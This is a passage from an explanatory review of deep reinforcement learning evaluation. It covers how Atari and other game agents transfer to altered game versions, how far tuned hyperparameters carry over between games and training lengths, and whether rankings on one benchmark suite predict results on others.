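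For this test, ViZDoom can already draw a top-down map of the level that shows only the parts the player has discovered. This map is close to the second version of Battleship, at least for the layout, because it records what the player has seen without revealing anything new. A map of the whole level is closer to the full board. A researcher could train one agent on the camera image and a blank map, and another on the camera image and the explored map, so that both networks have inputs of the same size. If the explored map didn't improve results on the deathmatch levels, that would confirm what the 2017 matches suggested, that programs could do well there without remembering where they had been.

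## Do trained agents cope with altered versions of the same game?

Almost every score so far comes from an agent playing the game it trained on. An agent that averages 390 points at Breakout may have learned to watch the ball and put the paddle under it, or it may have learned something narrower that works only while the game looks and behaves exactly as it did in training. Researchers can find out which by changing the game slightly and having the trained agent play it with its weights frozen, a test they call zero-shot transfer.

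### Modes and difficulty switches

The Atari 2600 had switches for game mode and difficulty, and many cartridges offered several versions of the same game. One mode of Space Invaders makes the aliens invisible until the player hits one. Its difficulty switch widens the player's cannon, which makes it an easier target. Machado and colleagues added these switches to the ALE, where 48 games have more than one version, with 414 versions in all. Commercial designers, not researchers, created these versions, and the console's small memory kept them from differing much.

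Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default versions of four games, then tested the policies on nine other versions. The table gives average scores over five runs for six of the nine. The second column shows the score from repeating the single best action throughout. The last two columns show scores after 50 million frames of training on the changed version, starting either from random weights or from the weights learned on the default game with regularisation.

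| Game and change | One action repeated | DQN from the default game | Same, with regularisation | Trained from scratch | Regularised weights, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, buses and heavier, faster traffic | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, cars that speed up and slow down | 7.5 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| H.E.R.O., starting at level 5 | 76 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 4,105 |
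| Breakout, invisible bricks | 1.8 | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 193 | 259 | 456 | 754 | 1,034 |
| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 175 | 179 | 290 | 518 | 583 |

A DQN agent trained on the default version of Freeway scored 31.4 there, but only half that when some of the cars changed speed, although the right strategy was still to go up and avoid traffic. With buses and heavier traffic, it did far worse than an agent that always held the joystick up. In H.E.R.O. and the invisible version of Space Invaders, the transferred policy was barely better than repeating one action.

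Farebrother and colleagues also tested the policies every 500,000 frames during training. On the two Freeway versions with buses, the score rose and then fell while the agent kept improving on the default game, which is the usual sign of overfitting. They saw no clear rise and fall in the other three games.

Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The researchers combined dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units during training, with a penalty on large weights. This raised the transferred score in seven of the nine altered versions, but sometimes by less than the variation between runs. The gain was clearest on Freeway, the game they had used to choose the strength of the regularisation. Regularisation also lowered scores on the default games, where the Breakout score after 50 million frames fell from 72.5 to 34.1.

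The weights were more useful as a starting point than as a finished policy. Further training from regularised weights beat training from scratch in eight of the nine versions. This comparison slightly favours the pretrained agent, which had 100 million frames in total, while the agent trained from scratch had 50 million. When given 100 million frames, the agent trained from scratch overtook the pretrained one on H.E.R.O. (5,027 points) but stayed behind on Breakout (55.2) and on Freeway with buses (7.5). Part of the pretrained agent's advantage on Freeway may come from a bias towards going up, which helps an agent find the rare rewards in that version.

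### Making the games easier

Many of the cartridge versions are harder for people too, so a lower score could reflect a harder game. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of changes to the games, including many simplifications. The games' source code is not public, so the software overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. An earlier tool from the same group, OCAtari, had identified which memory cells hold each object's position, colour and other properties. In Freeway, for example, cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to zero paints every car black.

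The collection later grew to more than 224 changes across 33 games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used 32 of these changes, in 17 games, to test six kinds of agent that play from pixels. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. Training used sticky actions, so the agents could not have been replaying memorised action sequences. Each agent played 30 episodes per condition, spread over three seeds.

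The researchers also recruited people online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. The results cover 128 people and 15 games, with one change per game. The table gives interquartile means for two of the agents and the average for the people.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed | People, original | People, changed |
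|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 | -1 | 94 | -3 | -2.8 | -0.9 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 301 | 9 | 281 | 0 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Pong, opponent freezes after its shot | 18 | -15 | 9 | 6 | -15.2 | -12.2 |
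| Ms. Pac-Man, a different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 3,652 | 631 | 997 | 674 |

A colour change in Boxing reduced PPO from near-perfect play to roughly the level of random play. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. IMPALA, which uses a larger network, coped best of the six agents and stayed above the human expert reference on average, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. However, DQN's score in Star Gunner rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stood still.

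People's scores rose clearly in 13 of the 15 games, dipped slightly in Bank Heist and fell in Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts, meaning rules that pick the right action for the wrong reason.

### What Pong agents watch

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height on the screen is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can learn to meet the ball by watching either the ball or the opponent, and during training it wins about equally often with either rule.

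Importance maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, but they can't show which rule an agent uses. They mark the ball and both paddles, as they would if the agent played the way a person does. The researchers instead kept the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so an agent that watches it should play just as well.

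Five of the six agents scored far lower. DQN fell from 19 to -15 and PPO from 18 to -15, while IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6. In an earlier experiment by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO scored 18.1 on the frozen-opponent version after training on it for 10 million frames, but -12.6 after training on the original. The ball alone therefore gives enough information to play well, but the agents trained on ordinary Pong had not learned to use it.

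There is good evidence that the agents depend on the opponent's paddle. Saying that they track it "instead of" the ball is a slightly stronger claim, because a paddle frozen in an unusual place is also an unfamiliar image and might disturb the network in other ways. A more direct test would be to move the opponent's paddle to a chosen height and check whether the agent's paddle follows.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

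Blüml and colleagues measure change relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, which is -20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO drops from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a change of -85%, while people improve from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, or +55%. People still lose heavily, though, and their final score of -12.2 is only about three points better than PPO's. The measure compares how players respond to a change, not how well they play, and beginners' scores have much less room to fall.

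The agents were also tested with frozen weights, whereas people could learn during their 15 minutes with the changed game. People always played that version last, so some of their improvement may come from ordinary practice. Their scores also varied widely, with a 95% interval of 167 to 2,834 on the original Frostbite.

A change that makes a game easier for people can make it harder for a reinforcement learning agent. When the monkeys are removed from Kangaroo, the agent can no longer earn points by punching them, and the main reward is at the top of a long climb. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on this version and on Donkey Kong without barrels, and it scored zero on both after 10 million frames. People averaged 12,200 and 50,000. Because PPO failed even with practice on these two versions, a score of zero from an agent trained only on the original game is little evidence that it learned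 shortcuts. In the other seven changed versions in that experiment, PPO did better when it trained on the change, so those failures do come from what the agent learned on the original.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If agents fail because they rely on particular pixels, giving them a description of the objects on the screen might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents that receive such descriptions, all trained with PPO. One received a mask that marks where objects are but omits their colours, so it was robust to colour changes by design. It scored 259 on ordinary Breakout and 256 when the paddle and ball turned red, whereas PPO with pixels fell from 391 to 4.

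Most of these agents still lost a large part of their score when the rules or the behaviour of objects changed. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees that use the objects' properties, were the most robust, losing less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games. But someone has to work out how to extract the objects for each game, so SCoBots lack some of the generality that made DQN attractive.

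### Training on more than one version

These failures can reasonably be blamed on the training. The agents were rewarded for scoring on one fixed game, in which a shortcut worked as well as the rule a person would use. For example, if the opponent always follows the ball, an agent has no reason to track the ball rather than the opponent. On this view, the remedy is to vary the game during training.

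Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, tested this remedy on levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games. They used 47 levels for training and 11 for testing, and the test levels mostly reuse objects and scenery from the training levels in new layouts. An agent earns up to 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed. It may practise each test level for a million steps, about 18.5 hours of play, and its score is the average over that practice.

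| Player | Without the training levels | After joint training on 47 levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 |
| People, after two hours on the training levels | | 7,438 |

Joint training doubled PPO's score but gave Rainbow a gain no larger than the variation between runs. The best agent with joint training scored only 14% higher than the best without it, and the joint training took hundreds of millions of extra steps to converge. Transfer also varied by level. Joint PPO scored 8,769 on one level of Green Hill Zone, above the human average of 8,166, but on a level of Star Light Zone it scored 1,445, while PPO without joint training scored 2,134. After the first few million steps, further joint training hardly improved the policy's score before it had practiced on the test levels, so most of the later benefit was faster learning on those levels.

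People had only an hour on each test level but scored more than twice as high as any agent. As on Atari, they already had everyday knowledge of objects, which agents may not be able to learn from 47 levels.

Procgen varies backgrounds, objects and layouts much more, but agents can still rely on anything that stays the same across levels. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the coin sits at the end of every training level. Later experiments that moved the coin showed that agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, a shortcut like the one in Pong.

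### How much a policy carries between Atari versions

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, tested all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, and found that policies transferred with more mixed results than the failures in the four-game DQN study might suggest. They trained a combination of Rainbow and IQN for 200 million steps on each version, and reported each transferred score as a percentage of the score achieved by the agent trained on that version.

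Policies from the default game usually did worse than the specialists, but often far better than untrained agents. On some versions of Breakout they beat the specialists. "Timed Breakout" shows the time in place of the score and otherwise moves the same way, yet agents trained on it learned poorly and did worse than agents trained on the default game. A transferred score above 100% of the specialist's can therefore simply mean that the specialist was weak.

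The effect of faster bombs in Space Invaders depended on whether the shields moved or the aliens were invisible, so testing changes one at a time can't show how a policy will handle several at once. The policy trained on the default game was often not the best one to transfer to a new version. For each version, the researchers identified the three best policies from the other versions and picked one of them at random for every episode. This reached a median above 40% of specialist performance in all three games, more than the default policy did, but finding the best three requires testing all the policies on the new version.

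Training the default policy for ten million more steps, a twentieth of what the specialists received, improved its scores in most versions and also beat training from scratch for the same time. Rusu and colleagues used only two seeds, tuned the settings separately for each version and reported the three best agents from each search, so their scores are closer to what a well-tuned agent can reach than to what a typical run achieves.

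### Separate games for training and testing

A stricter test gives the agent a new game from the same series. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of games from each of five Game Boy series and lets agents train only on the first. In the Pokémon series, for example, an agent can explore Pokémon Red but meets Pokémon Crystal only in the test. Agents receive no rewards, demonstrations or instructions while they explore. Each game has 50 short tasks, such as unlocking a door or winning a fight, for a total of 500.

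These agents are vision-language models, which already have broad knowledge from text and images, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of DQN or PPO. Without any practice, Gemini-3.6-Flash did best, completing 49.3% of the tasks. Success ranged from at most 22% in the Deja Vu series, which players control by pointing at objects and choosing from menus, to 84% for GPT-5-Mini in Bomberman Pocket. The models were smaller members of their families, so these figures are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

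The researchers then tried to improve an open model, Gemma-4-31B, through its own exploration of the training games. Two standard methods, training a model to predict the next screen and having the agent practise tasks it invented, made it worse. A third method rewarded an exploring agent for reaching unfamiliar screens and had the model write a guide from the most interesting stretches of play. The guides raised task completion by up to 22% in some games and lowered it by as much as 30% in others.

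Prior knowledge makes it hard to judge transfer in such models. The models answered questions about Pokémon Red almost perfectly, so good play in that game may depend heavily on what they had read. Ashok and colleagues therefore added two little-known Pokémon games made by fans, for which the same models correctly answered fewer than 30% of questions about how to progress. An agent with a memory system and several layers of planning played both games from the beginning but did not obtain its first Pokémon in either.

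## Do tuned settings carry over to other games and training lengths?

Researchers who move to a new game usually keep the hyperparameters from the old one, and the number of hyperparameters has grown. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted 16 in DQN, 25 in Rainbow and 34 in Agent57, excluding those that describe the network. A dispute over which algorithm was best at two hours of Atari showed that settings that suit one game or training length don't necessarily suit others, so using the published settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

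### SimPLe against Rainbow

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, an agent that trains mostly in simulation. It trains a network to predict the next screen and reward, trains a PPO policy inside those predictions, and repeats this cycle 15 times. It takes about 100,000 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in the simulated game. On more than half of the 26 test games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many real steps to reach SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as many.

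Kaiser and colleagues had spent considerable time tuning Rainbow, but they tuned it for a million steps, ten times SimPLe's budget. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, adapted Rainbow to 100,000 steps by changing three settings.

| Setting | Rainbow for 200 million frames | Rainbow for 100,000 agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent steps between network updates | 4 | 1 |
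| Agent steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Steps of reward counted in each learning target | 3 | 20 |

Under the original settings, Rainbow collects experience without learning for the first 20,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, then makes only 20,000 updates. The new settings allow about 98,000 updates. They also count 20 steps of reward in each target, which carries a reward back to earlier decisions faster.

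After 70,000 steps, the adapted agent, which other researchers call DER (data-efficient Rainbow), matched SimPLe's median score. By 100,000 steps its median was about 25% higher, and it scored better than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues had not tuned it exhaustively.

Rainbow's lead over SimPLe did not last, because the comparison used SimPLe's first published scores, which Kaiser and colleagues later improved. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) describes another retuned Rainbow, which beat SimPLe on exactly half of the games. In their revised paper, Kaiser and colleagues accept that SimPLe and the retuned Rainbows are level, with 13 games each. SimPLe still needs far more computation, since a full run takes more than three weeks.

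Most of SimPLe's original lead over Rainbow therefore came from Rainbow's settings, not from a weakness in Rainbow's algorithm. SimPLe's advantage also depended on training length, since its large lead over PPO at 100,000 steps had disappeared by 500,000.

### Twelve settings on 26 games

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested how often such problems arise. They varied 12 hyperparameters, including the batch size and the discount factor, in DER and in DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN designed for short training. Each agent played the 26 Atari 100k games with five seeds, for 100,000 agent steps and for 40 million frames, which is 100 times as long. The study took about 108,000 training runs.

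For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values they had tried from best to worst and measured how much the ranks changed between situations, such as two games. Their Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score is

$$\text{THC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\max_c r_{j}^{c} - \min_c r_{j}^{c}}{m-1}$$

where $m$ is the number of values and $r_j^c$ is the rank of value $j$ in situation $c$. Suppose three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another. Their ranks change by 2, 0 and 2. Dividing by $m-1=2$ gives 1, 0 and 1, and the average is 2/3. A score of 0 means that the order never changes, so a researcher can probably keep the old value. A high score means that the hyperparameter probably needs retuning.

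Values with overlapping confidence intervals get an averaged rank. If the intervals for all three batch sizes overlap in both games, each batch size ranks 2 and the score is 0. A low score can therefore mean that the best value carries over, that the hyperparameter hardly matters, or that five seeds were too few to detect a difference.

Good settings mostly carried over between the two agents, with every score below 0.5. The agents are similar, since both use Q-learning and make the same number of updates.

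Tuned settings mostly did not carry over between training lengths. Including about ten steps of reward in each target worked best at 100,000 agent steps, but at 40 million frames DER did best with only one. Convolutional layers a quarter of the normal width were the worst choice for short training and the best for long training. Adam's epsilon, a small constant that keeps the optimiser numerically stable, needed to be about 100 times larger in the longer runs.

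Settings carried over least between games. In the longer runs, a batch size of 4 was best for DrQ(ε) at Gopher, Asterix, Breakout and Seaquest, and worst at nearly all the other games. Kangaroo ranked the batch sizes in the reverse order to Gopher, so a researcher who tuned on Gopher would pick the worst one for Kangaroo. A single setting can have a large effect. At Gopher, DER's score was about 28 times as high when it counted one step of reward instead of ten, and 4.5 times as high with a batch size of 4 instead of 32.

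The THC score exaggerates how much more the rankings of settings change across games than across agents or training lengths. It is based on the largest change in rank, which tends to grow with the number of situations compared, and there were 26 games but only two agents and two training lengths. If five values were ranked at random, the score would average 0.4 across two situations and almost 1 across 26. The reversal between Gopher and Kangaroo doesn't depend on the score, so it is better evidence that settings fail to carry over between games.

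Retuning would take less compute if we knew which hyperparameters matter. *ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024) tested 256 settings each of PPO, DQN and SAC on up to 21 environments, including five Atari games. For most combinations of algorithm and environment, only two to four hyperparameters had a noticeable effect on performance, but which ones mattered varied between combinations.

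Retuning can also change the ranking of algorithms that learn from recorded play. When Omi and colleagues tuned several of them on 49 datasets, IQL overtook BCQ, which had been ahead with settings based on the original papers' advice. They also found a simple way to derive strong default settings from results on many datasets, so some transfer is possible when the defaults don't come from a single task.

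### Scoring algorithms by one setting

A researcher can tune an algorithm separately for each game or use one setting for all of them, and this can change which algorithm scores highest. The scores below are invented.

| Algorithm and setting | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first setting | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| A, second setting | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| B, first setting | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
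| B, second setting | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

When tuned separately for each game, A scores 0.9 and 0.7, an average of 0.80, which beats B's 0.75. With one setting for both games, A's best average is 0.65, and B scores higher.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, propose making the comparison with one setting, in four steps:

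1. Run every setting on every environment a few times.
2. Convert each score to the share of all recorded runs in that environment that it beats, so that the environments are comparable.
3. Choose the setting with the best average across environments.
4. Run that setting many more times and report the new scores.

The procedure was tested on six small control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with four algorithms, including DeepQ, a version of DQN with a different loss function. DeepQ looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with one setting for all six it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. The overall order of the four algorithms stayed the same, but the result weakens the case for using DeepQ on a new task without retuning it.

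The procedure needs few runs to rank algorithms overall. Patterson and colleagues collected 250 runs of every combination and used them to simulate 10,000 studies. With three runs per setting for tuning, every simulated study found the correct overall order. When they tuned separately for each task with ten runs, 31% of simulated studies got the order wrong on Acrobot, one of the six tasks. The comparison slightly favors their procedure, because ranking algorithms on one task is harder than ranking them by their average over six, and their procedure was also less consistent on single tasks.

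They also tested tuning on a few environments and reporting results on the full set, as Bellemare and colleagues recommended for the ALE. When they tuned on two of the six tasks, with three runs per setting, only about 40% of simulated studies gave the correct order. Atari researchers should take this as a warning, though the experiment did not include Atari games, which have more in common with each other than these tasks do. Tuning on all six tasks avoids the problem but leaves no unseen task for checking the chosen setting.

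The procedure has also helped to resolve a disagreement about whether DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, explores better when the random noise added to its actions is correlated from one step to the next or independent at each step. Patterson and colleagues chose one setting for each version across 28 simulated control tasks and found no meaningful difference. The version with correlated noise did better on only 10 of the 28.

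### Measuring sensitivity

Adkins and colleagues measure how much of an algorithm's performance depends on separate tuning. Their sensitivity score is the average score with separate tuning minus the best average with a single setting:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \Gamma(e,h)$$

Here $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the normalised score of setting $h$ in environment $e$, and $E$ is the set of environments. In the invented table, A's sensitivity is $0.80 - 0.65 = 0.15$ and B's is 0.

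They used the measure to study common modifications to PPO on five simulated robots, with 625 settings and 200 runs of each. Several rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. These all raised PPO's score with separate tuning but also made it more sensitive to its settings.

DreamerV3, an agent that trains inside a learned model of its environment, divides the advantage by the spread of recent returns, with a lower limit on the divisor. Developers have promoted such rescaling as a way to make a single setting work everywhere. In PPO, however, this version and a similar one without the limit raised sensitivity (the tuned score minus the single-setting score) by more than they raised the tuned score, so the single-setting score must have fallen. Both versions would therefore rank above plain PPO in a paper that tuned separately for each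 robot, but below it in a paper that used one setting.

Adkins and colleagues tested parts of DreamerV3 inside a different algorithm, so their results don't show that DreamerV3 itself is sensitive to its settings. The rewards for the five robots may also have been too similar in size for some of DreamerV3's techniques to help. The sensitivity measure depends on the environments chosen, so a researcher could make an algorithm seem less sensitive by adding easy environments in which every setting does well.

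Two equally sensitive algorithms may differ in how much work they take to tune. Adkins and colleagues also count the fewest hyperparameters that a researcher must tune for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Some versions of PPO gained little from tuning more than three of the four hyperparameters tested, while others kept improving with each one.

### Agents that keep the same settings

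Algorithms designed for different benchmarks often have very different settings. Rainbow, designed for Atari, uses a learning rate of 0.0000625, while TD3, a common algorithm for simulated robots, uses 0.001, 16 times higher. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need to change settings between benchmarks. They credit DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which both learn a model of their environment, with strong results on varied benchmarks without retuning, but consider both slow and complicated.

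The MR.Q agent first converts its input, whether an image or a list of numbers, into a vector. It trains this vector to help predict the reward, the next vector and whether the episode will end. The networks that choose actions and estimate values use only these vectors, so they don't need different settings for each kind of input. With one set of hyperparameters, MR.Q was competitive with specialised and general agents across 118 environments from four benchmarks, including Atari.

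Even general agents may need some adjustment. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trains agents on Atari, simulated control and text adventure games with the same learning rate and most other settings. But it divides the range of possible rewards and values into 601 bins for Atari and 101 for the other two, and it uses a deeper network for 26 Atari games than for eight.

These agents are good evidence that careful design can reduce the need for retuning. They are consistent with the findings about Gopher and Kangaroo, because a setting can give a competitive average and still be far from the best for individual games. Fujimoto and colleagues drew on earlier work to find design choices that performed well across the benchmarks, so MR.Q's results are weaker evidence about kinds of problem its designers had not considered.

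In experiments with Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by eating pellets, *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) tuned several algorithms separately on small pellet-collecting games and then tried each game's best settings on the others. No single setting was robust across all the games, but DQN's best scores hardly changed when its settings came from another game. The researchers could run only three seeds per setting, which they acknowledge is too few for an accurate estimate, so DQN's apparent robustness may be partly luck.

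## Do rankings on game suites predict results on other problems?

A team that expects to retune an algorithm's settings for a new problem may still use Atari results to choose the algorithm. This is sound only if the algorithms that do best on Atari also tend to do best elsewhere, and few researchers have tested that directly.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would run the same algorithms on two suites. Researchers would tune them all by the same rule, for example one setting per suite and an equal number of trials, and use enough seeds to tell them apart. They could then measure how well the two rankings agree. Kendall's tau does this by counting pairs of algorithms:

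$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of algorithms, $C$ is the number of pairs that finish in the same order on both suites, and $D$ is the number that finish in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

Suppose four algorithms finish in the order W, X, Y, Z on Atari and X, W, Y, Z on a set of robot tasks. Only one of the six pairs changes order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If Y and Z had changed places instead, tau would also be 0.67, but W would have won on both suites. Tau treats every pair alike, so it should be read together with the winner on each suite.

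Two suites can easily rank a few algorithms similarly by chance. Four algorithms can finish in 24 different orders, and four of those orders give a Kendall's tau of about 0.67 or higher, so unrelated suites would agree this well one time in six. With ten algorithms, it would happen less than one time in 200. Using too few seeds can hide real agreement, because it adds random errors to each ranking. Researchers could allow for this by computing tau between two separate sets of runs on Atari, which shows how much agreement the experiment could detect.

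Few studies come close to this design. Omi and colleagues ranked offline algorithms on random subsets of their datasets and on the full collection, then measured the agreement with Kendall's tau. Agreement was higher and varied less with larger subsets. Becktepe and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare 256 hyperparameter settings on a subset of environments and on the full set. The correlation stayed above 0.85 throughout training. In both cases the subset is part of the full set, so some agreement is guaranteed. Neither result shows whether rankings would hold on a problem outside the collection.

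Rankings can change even within Atari, as DQN's and Rainbow's did when Castro changed the list of games. A new problem may resemble a few games much more than the others, so ideally a ranking would hold however the games are weighted. Jordan and colleagues estimate that finding the best algorithm under the least favourable weighting could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm does best on every game.

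In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues subtitle their section on ranking algorithms "maybe don't". They argue that nobody has defined the full range of problems an algorithm might be used on, and that Atari is a small, biased sample of that range. They think explanations of why an algorithm behaves as it does are more likely to generalise than rankings.

### Rainbow's components on smaller problems

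Rainbow adds six components to DQN, including distributional reinforcement learning, which makes the network predict the probabilities of different returns instead of only their average. In 2018, Hessel and colleagues measured what each component contributed on the Atari suite. Training an agent on one game takes about five days on a graphics processor, so five runs on each of 57 games take about 1,425 processor-days, before any tuning.

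Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, asked whether Hessel and colleagues would have reached the same conclusions on problems that need much less computation. They used four classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart (100 runs each), and the five MinAtar games, which take place on a 10 by 10 grid (10 runs each). They added each Rainbow component to DQN, removed each one from the full Rainbow, and searched for a suitable learning rate each time.

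The agent with all six components was still the best overall choice on the smaller problems, so the main conclusion held, but some narrower ones did not. The table compares results on Atari with those on the smaller problems. QR-DQN and IQN are later distributional methods that describe the range of returns by its quantiles. M-DQN and M-IQN use the Munchausen method, which adds a term to the reward that depends on how strongly the policy favours the chosen action.

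| Comparison | Full Atari games | Classic control | MinAtar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional learning added to DQN | Helps | Can hurt (Acrobot) | Can hurt (Freeway) |
| Rainbow with quantile methods, against ordinary Rainbow | Not tested | Worse | Better, except on Freeway |
| M-DQN against DQN | Better | Little difference | Better |
| M-IQN against IQN | Better | Little difference | No clear gain |

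A researcher choosing between ordinary Rainbow and its quantile versions would therefore choose differently depending on whether they tested on classic control or MinAtar. Obando-Ceron and Castro suggest that quantile methods may help more in networks with convolutional layers, which process images. They used such layers for MinAtar but not for classic control.

One finding from the small problems did carry over to Atari. DQN normally trains with the RMSProp optimiser and the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. On every small problem, mean squared error worked much better than the Huber loss when combined with the Adam optimiser. Obando-Ceron and Castro then compared DQN's original combination with Adam and mean squared error on 60 Atari games, with five runs each, and the new combination did far better. With RMSProp, however, the Huber loss tended to do better, so the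 result applies to the combination of loss and optimiser, not to either one alone.

Obando-Ceron and Castro's results are moderately good evidence that large differences between algorithms can carry over from one suite to another, but weak evidence about small differences. They compared learning curves and did not compute a rank correlation. They raised the number of runs on classic control from ten to 100 because ten had been inconclusive, but kept ten for MinAtar. MinAtar also imitates Atari games, so agreement between the two is weak evidence about problems that don't resemble Atari. The successful transfer was from small problems to Atari, whereas a team with a new application needs transfer from Atari to something else.

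### Two versions of a hopping robot

Rankings can change between problems that look almost the same. The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. Researchers commonly use either OpenAI's Gym version or the DeepMind Control suite version, which run on the same physics simulator. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested four algorithms on both versions, with 30 seeds. Three of the algorithms learn from rewards, namely SAC, which does not learn a model of the environment, and MBPO and ALM, which do.

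| Version | How an episode ends | Reward | SAC | MBPO and ALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | When the robot falls | For staying upright and moving forward, minus a small cost for effort | Solves it | As good as SAC or better |
| DeepMind Control | After 1,000 steps | Between 0 and 1 at each step, and 0 after a fall | Struggles | No reward at all |

SAC moved from tied or last to first. The DeepMind version also gives the robot an extra joint, which changes what the agent senses and controls. Voelcker and colleagues suspected that the main cause was the different rule for ending episodes, so they tested a third version, Gym without early endings. MBPO did poorly there, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so the rule can't explain the whole reversal.

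The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, receives no reward from the task. It trains the robot to develop skills that a second network can tell apart. In the original experiments, which used the Gym version, the robot learned varied ways of moving. On the DeepMind version, it mostly froze in distinct poses, which satisfied the algorithm's objective equally well. A researcher who had used only the DeepMind version would probably have described DIAYN as a way to learn poses.

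The experiment may have tested hyperparameters as much as algorithms, because developers had published all four algorithms on the Gym version and Voelcker and colleagues kept the original settings. However, moderate retuning did not fix the poor results of MBPO or ALM on the DeepMind version. At least one algorithm that learns a model, TD-MPC2, does well there.

A second objection is that we should expect different results from two tasks with different joints and rewards. Voelcker and colleagues answer that researchers choose benchmarks by descriptions such as "legged robot", which are of little use if results don't carry over between two tasks that share the description. They point to image recognition, where classifiers kept their ImageNet ranking in a later replication of the benchmark. A comparison of four algorithms on one robot can't show how common such reversals are in reinforcement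 learning, but it does show that they can occur between tasks with similar appearance and goals.

### A learning rule optimised on Atari

Human researchers have spent years keeping the ideas that raise Atari scores and dropping those that don't. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, automated this kind of selection, and their work offers the most direct evidence that a learning method shaped by Atari can work elsewhere. Their method, DiscoRL, replaces the hand-written equations that update an agent with a neural network:

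1. Each agent in a large population plays its own game and produces a policy, along with extra predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance.
2. A shared "meta-network" takes in these outputs and the agent's rewards, and determines how the agent should change.
3. The software estimates how well the agents perform after learning in this way, and adjusts the meta-network to improve that performance.
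4. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents on other games.

Oh and colleagues discovered a learning rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and tested it unchanged on the 16 Procgen games and the 30 DeepMind Lab levels of DMLab-30. They then added those two suites to the discovery process and produced a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which they had used to discover either rule. Each test trained new agents from fresh weights, so only the learning rule transferred.

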